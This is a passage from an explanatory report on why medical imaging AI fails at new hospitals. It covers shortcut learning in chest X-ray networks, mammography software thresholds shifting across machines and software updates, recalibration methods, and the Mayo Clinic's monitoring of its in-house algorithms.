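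Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labels also contributed to the original difference in pneumonia rates. Mount Sinai's labeling program counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the others used. A network that recognized Mount Sinai could therefore also predict which labeling rule applied.

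### Portable scanners, chest drains and COVID-19

Shortcuts can arise within a single hospital too. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41 percent) than in the emergency department (33 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text labeling the side of the body and the portable scanner. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

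X-rays can also show signs of treatment. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in hospital archives show the tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labeled the drains and found an AUC of 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

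The average looked good because 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. Patients without drains need the software most, because nobody has treated them yet and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Averaging results for small and large hemorrhages causes the same problem, but here the easy cases were easy partly because a doctor had already diagnosed them.

An extreme case arose in 2020, when researchers in a hurry trained networks on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to see what they learn. Their positive images were 408 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their negative images came from ChestX-ray14.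 The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

To find out which cues the networks used, the team swapped the left or right markers between one positive and one negative image. The swap multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided the positive image's by about 280 (a decrease of 5.63). Of 1,000 swaps of random patches the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

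DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on X-rays from outside hospitals. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it didn't help either, which suggests that mismatched label definitions weren't the main cause. The networks had probably learned some real signs of the disease, since tools that show which pixels influenced a prediction sometimes highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

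### Why internal tests cannot choose between networks

In the pooled pneumonia data, networks scored best on internal tests by using the hospital cue, so any well-trained network would tend to use it. Sometimes a network can fit the training data equally well using the shortcut or signs of the disease, and which one it learns depends on chance.

Suppose every training scan with a pneumothorax shows both a thin line at the lung's edge and a drain, and every other scan shows neither. A simple model computes z = a × line + b × drain − 2, where "line" and "drain" are 1 if present and 0 if absent, and converts z to a score with the usual formula. Three versions of the model have different weights:

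| Weight for line (a) | Weight for drain (b) | Score with both | Score with neither | Score with line but no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three versions have the same training loss and the same score on every internal test scan. They differ only on untreated patients, and the training hospital's data include none, so no internal test, however large, can show which version is safe.

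D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs were close together on the standard test set but varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on each of the four camera types used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

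These were eye photographs, so the size of the spread may be different for X-rays, but the same reasoning applies. Developers often train several networks and keep the one with the best internal score. If the scores are nearly equal, they are almost no help in predicting which network will work best at another hospital.

### Public X-ray collections and their labels

Much of the research on chest X-rays uses the same few public collections. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, the NIH's ChestX-ray14 and PadChest from Spain. They used only X-rays taken with the beam entering through the back, to remove one obvious difference between the collections. The table gives the AUC of one network, DenseNet-161, averaged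 over five findings and a "no finding" label.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

Many of the scores on outside data were close to chance, and they varied unpredictably between networks. ResNet50 and DenseNet-161, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, performed about equally well on that dataset (0.873 for ResNet50), but on PadChest ResNet50 scored 0.841 and DenseNet-161 scored 0.490.

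Other studies have found much smaller losses. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes a study by Pan and colleagues of networks that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, trained at either the NIH or Rhode Island Hospital. On each hospital's scans, the network trained at the other hospital scored at most 5.2 percent below the one trained there, and the NIH network scored higher on Rhode Island's scans (0.924) than on the NIH's (0.900). Sorting normal from abnormal is a broader task than naming the disease. Rafferty and colleagues also had to match findings that each collection defined differently, and differences in how the collections process their images may have contributed to the near-chance scores. Their results are good evidence that these collections are not interchangeable, but they are weak evidence of how much performance a commercial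 product will lose at a new hospital.

The team set each network's threshold on data from the same source as its training data, then used that threshold on data from other sources. There, most networks flagged almost every X-ray as pneumonia. ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 99.9 percent and a specificity of 0.1 percent on MIMIC-CXR. It also ranked the X-rays less accurately, with the AUC falling from 0.914 to 0.664. A uniform upward shift in scores could explain the false positives but not the drop in AUC.

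Another network learned to identify which collection an image came from. It was correct for at least 99.9 percent of the images from three of the collections and 90 percent of those from CheXpert, so the hospital cue that Zech and colleagues found in 2018 is still easy to learn from the data researchers use.

Label errors add to the problem. Two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and agreed with only 49 to 59 percent of the labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35 percent and the other with 15 percent. Subtle disease explains some of this, since they also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. But in 64 of 70 disputed CheXpert cases, the original report supported the radiologist's correction, and the labeling program had misread it. In one example from MIMIC-CXR, the program labeled a patient as having pneumonia although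 the report said that nothing suggested it.

The sample contained 20 images per label, which overstates the error rate for a whole collection because "no finding" is much more common than pneumonia or pneumothorax. The radiologists accepted that label 75 to 85 percent of the time. For rare diseases, the low acceptance rates are the relevant ones. A network that reproduced the labeling program's errors would look better than it is.

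Some labels are correct about the patient but misleading about the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that ChestX-ray14 includes positive labels on images taken after treatment. The paper therefore repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

### Large pretrained models and the same shortcuts

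Developers who adapt a foundation model to a disease often train only a small final part of it. This needs fewer labeled scans, but that part can still learn from the labels to associate chest drains with pneumothorax.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested this on CheXpert. They arranged the training data so that 75 percent of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, while most of the others had none. They then tested the networks on scans that followed this pattern and on scans that reversed it. A conventional network had an AUC of 0.995 on the first kind and 0.23 on the second, which is far worse than guessing. In 77 percent of the pairs from the reversed scans, the network gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to a patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

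Two foundation models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, did better overall but were still influenced by the drain. MedImageInsight's scores were too high for patients with drains and too low for patients without. According to its documentation, its training data did not include CheXpert, so the final part of the model probably learned the shortcut from the new labels.

Models that learn from pairs of images and reports show a similar weakness. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), used drain labels to test six of these models, and that all six did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. Pedersen and colleagues also tested one of these models, MedCLIP, themselves and found a small gap, with an AUC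 of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without.

The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Each figure measures only how well the model ranks patients within one group, where either everyone has a drain or nobody does, so the drain can't help tell them apart. Pedersen and colleagues found signs of a shortcut inside the network. Among patients without a pneumothorax, its confidence in the later layers was higher for those with a drain.

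The drain labels are also doubtful. Another network produced the labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and it marked drains in 46 percent of the test images, a surprisingly high share. It also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images and found that three showed a visible drain but were labeled "no drain". They also found a grayed-out image in ChestX-ray14 and, in PadChest, an X-ray of a skull labeled with lung diseases.

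A network can also use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. If fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart often occur together, a network that learns both from reports can use one to predict the other. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. The paper's experiments suggest that leading networks for detecting several diseases at once may use this kind of shortcut.

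### How well the remedies work

Adding hospitals to the training data seems to help. In Indiana, the network trained on both of the other sources reached 0.815, while the networks trained on only one reached 0.725 and 0.756. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain is likely but not certain. The combined network's internal score was also the most misleading of the three, so a developer who pools data from several hospitals needs to test the network at a hospital that contributed none. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data is no guarantee and recommends that developers check their images for such cues before training.

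Balancing removes the link between the cue and the disease. In the experiment with equal pneumonia rates, the internal and Indiana scores were nearly the same (0.739 and 0.732), mostly because the internal score was lower and less inflated. The evidence for balancing drains is firmer. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data by drain. Balancing only works for cues that someone has thought of and labeled.

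Kina and Petersen corrected the scores instead of the data. Suppose 75 percent of the training scans with a drain show a pneumothorax, and 25 percent of those without a drain do. A well-calibrated network builds these rates into its scores. To convert a score r from a group with prevalence π to the score it would have at a prevalence of 50 percent, the formula is

r′ = (r/π) / (r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π))

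The correction lowers the score of a patient with a drain from 0.60 to 0.33 and raises the score of a patient without one from 0.40 to 0.67, so the second patient now ranks higher. Kina and Petersen's procedure fits a more flexible correction based on the same idea. It raised the conventional network's AUC on the reversed scans from 0.23 to 0.73, which means that the network had learned real signs of pneumothorax but the drain had outweighed them in its scores. On the scans that followed the training pattern, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data did less well on a measure that combines both kinds of scan (0.56, compared with 0.73). The test set had only 100 images, and the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

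Cropping an X-ray to the lungs doesn't always hide which hospital it came from. It removes the markers and the shoulders, but most regions of the NIH's X-rays were enough to identify the hospital. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* cites work by Bassi and Attux, whose network was given only the lungs and still showed a bias toward its own database. Cropping also leaves sharpness and contrast unchanged. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect differences in sharpness and contrast, and found that both could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection. The паper found no such shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had assembled, which suggests that careful collection can prevent some shortcuts that cropping can't remove.

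External testing has exposed more of these failures than any other method, but it catches only the cues that change between hospitals. It can miss a model's reliance on chest drains, which accompany treated pneumothorax almost everywhere, or on signs of a portable scanner, which most hospitals use for their sickest patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could survive an external test. Automatic alarms for unusual images may not help, because subtle differences in how a hospital acquires its images can reduce accuracy without triggering them, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

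External testing can reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital if researchers report results separately for patients without the cue. Software can help find these groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in one cluster with many errors, compared with 84 percent in one with few. Pan and colleagues recommend that every hospital first run new software behind the scenes on its own scans. For a pneumothorax detector, the most important result of such a trial would be its sensitivity in patients who don't yet have a drain.

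## Breast-screening software on different mammography machines

A network can fail at a new hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because a different machine can shift all the network's scores relative to the threshold. Breast screening is a good place to measure this, because each program examines thousands of women and records its recall rate, the share it calls back for further tests.

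In the UK, women between about 50 and 70 can have a screening mammogram every three years. Two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. The NHS considers a recall rate below 9 percent acceptable.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

In 2023, a team led from the University of Aberdeen published a test of Mia, a program from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies. The team ran it on past mammograms from 55,916 women who had attended screening in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. The screening service had recalled 5.0 percent of them. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. At Kheiron's threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 48.3 percent of the 45,444 women in the test set. The team used the others to adjust the threshold.

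Mia was good at telling cancers from healthy breasts, with an AUC of 0.95, but its scores were too high for the threshold. All five mammography machines in Grampian were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic machine.

The team gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations from the service, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. When the team applied it month by month, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different date. The DICOM tags, which are data stored with each image, showed that the machine's software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 on those dates. Mia, which hadn't changed, would have recalled between 8.3 and 13.2 percent of women a month with version 1.7 and between 23.8 and 38.6 percent with version 1.8, about three times as many. The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible, since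 a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Human readers coped well with the new images, and the first reader's specificity was 95.1 percent before the upgrade and 95.6 percent after.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new one.

| | Recall rate | Screen-detected cancers flagged (of 303) | PPV |
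|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, local thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

The local thresholds would have spared 16,033 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. Mia's recall rate was still well above the NHS limit, so human readers would need to filter the cases it flags, as Kheiron recommends.

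With the local thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1 percent), which are cancers found between screening rounds after readers passed a mammogram as normal. Some of the 47 were probably flagged by chance, since Mia flagged 12.4 percent of the women without a screen-detected cancer, and at that rate it would flag about 17 of any 138 women. It flagged all 3 interval cancers that reviewers could clearly see on the earlier mammogram, but also 15 of the 56 that they could not see on it.

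### Two bell curves and one threshold

A simple model shows how much a shift in the scores can change the numbers of recalls and missed cancers. Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve with a mean of 2. The threshold is 1.645. For a group with mean m, the share of scores above the threshold is

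1 − Φ(1.645 − m)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives 5 percent of healthy women and 64 percent of women with cancer. If an upgrade to the X-ray machine adds 0.5 to every score, both curves move to the right while the threshold stays where it is. If the upgrade subtracts 0.5, they move to the left. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer.

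| Change in every score | Healthy women recalled | Sensitivity | False alarms | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 64% | 496 | 51 |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 1,251 | 64 |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 159 | 35 |

The AUC is 0.92 in all three rows because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. In this model, the increase in Scotland from roughly 11 to 31 percent corresponds to a shift of about 0.75.

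After an upward shift, clinics fill up within weeks and someone looks for the reason. A downward shift draws no complaints, because the software sends fewer women to arbitration and most of its remaining flags look sensible. But the software also misses cancer in 16 more women in every 10,000. If the human reader misses the cancer too, it may go undetected until it causes symptoms or until the next screening three years later.

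In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish screening images from GE and Philips machines. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems detected 13 to 33 percent fewer cancers on GE images than with the correct thresholds. False positives also fell, by 39 to 78 percent, which a department could mistake for an improvement. Using GE thresholds on Philips images raised cancer detection by 11 to 33 percent and false positives by 63 to 442 percent.

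### Google's system in London

Google could check whether its own system's results would change in live use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screening round. This makes all the sensitivities look low, because many of the cancers found later were tiny or absent at the time of the mammogram.

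| | Google's system | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The system's sensitivity was significantly higher, and its specificity was within the team's preset 5-point margin. Its sensitivity for cancers detected by screening was 91.3 percent. It did especially well on women attending for the first time, with a recall rate of 7.1 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for the first reader. These women had no earlier mammograms, which human readers usually use for comparison.

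The system flagged 25 percent of the interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues also checked the location of its marks, which the Scottish team did not report. In the flagged cancers, the system marked the correct breast in 88 percent and the tumor itself in 58 percent. A mark in the wrong place might not help, because doctors at the recall appointment could examine the wrong area and send the woman home.

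The old data already showed a higher recall rate on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic model used in Grampian. The system recalled 10.9 percent of women in 4,692 examinations on that model, compared with 6.3 percent on the older Lorad Selenia, which produced most of the Hologic images. Two companies' products had therefore recalled too many women on the same model of machine.

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the system on new mammograms from two London screening services with 12 sites. It ran in shadow mode, so the readers did not see its output and it did not affect the women's care. Of 10,878 cases, 9,266 met the system's requirements. The team had chosen a starting threshold for each service using mammograms taken around 2016, and it checked the recall rates after about two weeks.

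| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System's recall rate, starting threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System's recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader's, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team couldn't wait for cancer diagnoses, so it used the recall rate as a substitute. It aimed for a threshold at which the system's recall rate would be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted number of arbitrations would stay below 2.5 times the usual number. It then used the scores from the live cases to raise both thresholds. After this change, the system's recall rate was exactly 2 points above the first reader's at service 1 but still more than 5 points above it at service 2, so one adjustment was not enough there.

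The limit on arbitration matters because a panel's review takes about 132 seconds of readers' time, compared with 25 seconds for an ordinary reading. In a simulation on the old mammograms, replacing the second reader with the system cut total reading time by 32 percent, even though arbitration readings rose by 60 percent. A recall rate nearly twice as high as intended could eliminate much of that saving.

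Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over the roughly eight years between the two sets of mammograms. The services had introduced a new machine, the Selenia Dimensions. The human readers, especially at service 2, now recalled fewer healthy women, which widened the gap between them and the system. The mix of women also changed, and cancer was more common after the threshold reset. The study doesn't separate these effects, but judging by the old mammograms, the new machine was probably a major cause.

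The system ranked the live cases as accurately as the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both. But the live cases included only 73 cancers, and the team followed the women for only three months. If a new threshold had been too high, the missed cancers might not have been found until long after the study ended.

### Three makes of machine in one Swiss program

The Scottish and London machines raised the scores, but one make of machine in eastern Switzerland lowered them. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, August 2026) examined 22,673 mammograms from six sites of the screening program in the canton of St. Gallen. ProFound AI, a program from the American company iCAD, scored them from 0 to 100.

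The team chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. For all the machines together, that threshold was 23. The team then repeated the calculation for each make.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 62 | 33 | 20 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
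| Flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Threshold for that machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at that threshold | 4 | 8 | 2 |

At the common threshold, the software missed more than a third of the screen-detected cancers on the Philips machines. This was hard to see in the overall results, in which the software would have detected 4.81 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.07 for the two radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software made up for some of its misses by flagging 10 of 15 cancers that emerged within a year of a mammogram.

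After adjustment for patients' age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery, the average score on the Philips machines was still about 10 points lower than on the others, so these factors don't explain the low scores.

Blum and colleagues suspect that iCAD trained the software on too few Philips images. A company executive told them that most of the roughly 6 million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but iCAD has published no detailed breakdown. The researchers mention other possible causes, such as differences in image processing or breast positioning. The software was licensed for all three makes, and neither the screening program nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed so much.

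Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent and the number of missed screen-detected cancers from 16 to 14. On the Philips machines, sensitivity (counting cancers that emerged within a year) rose from 66 to 77 percent, still far below the radiologists' 94 percent. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening program may have to stop using the software on some machines.

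That may be right, but these results don't prove it. The chosen threshold flagged only 8.4 percent of women on the Philips machines and 17.2 percent on the GE ones, and a lower threshold might have caught more of the Philips cancers without too many false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6 percent for Philips, only two or three points below the other makes, and the Philips result is based on 35 cancers. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones.

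The Swedish results suggest that Philips images are not inherently harder for software. All three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE ones. A threshold set on GE images caused too many recalls on the Swedish Philips machines but would have caused too few in St. Gallen. The direction of the error seems to depend on the combination of software and machine, so a hospital can't predict it from experience with another product.

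Different thresholds can mislead radiologists who see the scores. In St. Gallen, a score of 20 would be suspicious on a Philips image but unremarkable on a Siemens one. A radiologist who reads images from both and doesn't know this could dismiss a cancer because of its low score.

### How to reset a threshold

Recalibration changes only the threshold or the scale of the scores, not the network's weights. A hospital that knows which women had cancer first collects past mammograms from the machine, taken with the machine's current software, and runs the AI on them. It then chooses a goal, such as flagging 90 percent of cancers, and picks the threshold that meets it. The hospital checks the result on mammograms that it didn't use to choose the threshold, and watches the recall rate once the new threshold is in use.

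Finding enough cancers is difficult. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. If screening detects 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a program would need 19,000 to 25,000 examinations, somewhat more than the 10,000 to 15,000 they suggest. Adding cancers from other years reduces the number of examinations needed. In the Swedish data, testing on 867 examinations with cancer and 4,334 without gave almost the same results as testing on the same cancers and all 40,022 healthy examinations, once the researchers had corrected for the high share of cancers.

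The mammograms used to set the threshold also have to resemble those on which the hospital will use the software. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds on deliberately unsuitable sets of mammograms, then applied those thresholds to the full Swedish data. False positives rose by 130 to 232 percent when the set included only women in their forties, by 27 to 35 percent when it left out the women with the densest breasts, and by 87 to 130 percent when it combined recent cancers with healthy examinations from earlier years. This last increase occurred mainly because the machines and their software had changed in between.

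A hospital can match a chosen recall rate with far fewer examinations, because it doesn't need to know who had cancer. To flag 5 percent of women, it can set the threshold just below the 50th highest score among the last 1,000 women screened. The standard error of a recall rate p measured on n women is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the true rate would probably lie between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. With 250 women, the range would be 2.3 to 7.7 percent.

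Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, extend this idea to the whole range of scores. Their method needs a reference set of scores from a machine on which the threshold works and a set of recent scores from the new machine. It calculates the share of scores below each value in each set, then matches values with equal shares. If 95 percent of scores lie below 0.30 on the old machine and below 0.45 on the new one, the method converts 0.45 to 0.30. It does the same at every other level, so the old threshold can stay and the AUC does not change.

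The team, several of whom worked for Kheiron, tested the method on a research network whose threshold they had set on Hologic images. On images from an IMS Giotto machine, the method raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 130 to 165 percent. On Siemens and GE images, it hardly changed the sum but restored the intended balance between the two. Images from about 250 women screened on the new machine were enough for good results, and images from 500 women, whom many sites screen within days, gave stable ones.

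The method assumes that cancer is about as common among the new women as among those in the reference set. Suppose the software flags 5 percent of women in the reference set, and the hospital uses it in a clinic where 10 percent of women have cancer. The method would still adjust the scores until about 5 percent were flagged, so the software would miss at least half of the cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction, so that someone can check whether the machine or the patients have changed. Statistical drift alarms can prompt such a check, but they don't identify the cause. A manufacturer would also have to agree with regulators in advance on how far its authorized product may adjust itself.

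Each machine may need its own correction. In Scotland, the single threshold of 0.2938 was reasonable for machines with the old software but far too low for those with the new software. Even with separate thresholds for the two versions, the recall rate ranged from 11.9 percent on one machine to 15.5 percent on another. But some machines are used to screen too few women to set a threshold based on cancers. One Scottish mobile unit had only 839 examinations in the test set, and only 5 of the women had a screen-detected cancer. The Aberdeen team doubted that many screening centers had the data or expertise to recalibrate on their own, and proposed a national system to help set thresholds.

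Changing the threshold cannot make up for a low AUC. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.89. They estimate that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.73 and 0.96. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that flags 5 percent of healthy women would detect 22 percent of cancers at the lower AUC and 80 percent at the higher one. The range covers different products and different ways of counting cancers, so the variation for any one product is probably smaller. Still, a hospital should check the AUC on its own mammograms before assuming a new threshold will solve the problem.

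### When the AI product is updated

Updates to the AI itself can also change the scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara program on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 1 to 7 means low risk and 10 means high risk.

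| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Screen-detected cancers scored 1–7 (of 737) | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Radiologists' false alarms scored 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better by most measures. Its AUC for screen-detected cancers was 0.976, up from 0.949, and it put far fewer of these cancers in the low-risk group. The second improvement matters most to programs in which radiologists give low-risk examinations less attention.

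The number of cancers with a score of 10 increased by 47 because 58 rose to 10 and 11 fell below it. For 3 of those 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among interval cancers, the total with a score of 10 was nearly identical, although 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. A hospital that compared only the totals would miss these changes.

The new version also gave a score of 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. If a screening program used the score to help decide whom to recall, the software would more often support the radiologists' false alarms. Screen-detected cancers are the ones radiologists found, so the results may partly mean that version 2.1's scores match radiologists' decisions more often, whether those decisions are right or wrong. Interval cancers are a better test of whether software can find what radiologists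 miss, and Larsen and colleagues found no overall improvement on those.

All the Norwegian mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine, so the effect of the update on images from other makes is unknown. Trial evidence can also become outdated. In MASAI, a large randomized trial in Sweden, radiologists using Transpara 1.7 found 29 percent more cancers than under standard double reading. That result was published in 2025, but version 2.1 had been available for clinical use since December 2024. Before switching versions, a hospital can run its own stored mammograms through both and examine every known cancer whose score falls.

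## Monitoring 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Aberdeen team found the effect of the mammography upgrade years later, in old data. A hospital that uses AI every day needs to notice such a change within days or weeks. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, tries to do this for 17 algorithms that its own staff developed. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. One that measures body composition on CT accounts for about 8,200 of those runs, while three others run only three or four times a week.

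Most of the 17 algorithms outline organs, measure them or improve images, rather than flag disease. A typical error would be an outline that misses part of a kidney. The team released its first algorithm in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in the spring of 2024. Before then, it often learned of a problem when a radiologist reported that a result was missing.

### From the scanner to the reviewer

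When a patient has a CT scan of the arteries in the neck and brain, the scanner produces several series, or stacks of images. It stores DICOM tags with each series, including the scanner model, the slice thickness and a short description. A router compares these tags with each algorithm's rules. If a series matches the rule for the blood-vessel model, a program called DEWEY starts the model on a computing cluster and passes it the location of the images. The model outlines the arteries, and DEWEY converts the outline to DICOM format and sends it to the hospital's archive.

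A specialist in correcting such outlines then checks the outline, and a clinician inspects it before the hospital uses it for a 3D picture or a printed model. Four of the 17 algorithms get this review. For another four, radiologists look at the result in a viewer called ROCKET and accept it, reject it or send it to a specialist for correction. Staff also review the output of the other nine, but the hospital keeps no formal record of their decisions. Anyone who finds an error can file a ticket for the IT staff to investigate.

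The IT staff get automatic email alerts every day about failed runs and high memory use. Every week, the team looks at run counts, failures and changes in scanner settings or patients. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth, compares the scans that failed with those that succeeded, and asks users for comments.

The automatic alerts cover technical failures, in which a run produces no output, for example because a computer runs out of memory. If a run finishes but puts the outline in the wrong place, the team depends on a person to notice.

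### A renamed series

The tractography algorithm, which maps nerve fibers on brain MRI, runs about 29 times a week on average. At one point the count dropped to zero, which the team noticed from a weekly email and a control chart. No series with the expected description was reaching the algorithm. The team asked the MRI technologists and learned that the description had changed, so the routing rule no longer matched it. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team updated the rule.

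The count for an algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy also dropped to zero. This time the scanners were still producing series with the right description, but a change in the hospital's computer systems had made it impossible to route them to the algorithm. The department that had asked for the algorithm pointed out that another model was already available, so the team retired the old one.

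A third alert came when radiologists' interactions with the body-composition results in ROCKET jumped unexpectedly in one week. The team traced many of them to one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm but had been clicking on the body-composition results listed beside them. Because an interaction in ROCKET can put information into a patient's record, the team explained the mistake to the user and revised its training materials.

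### Photon-counting scanners and the blood-vessel model

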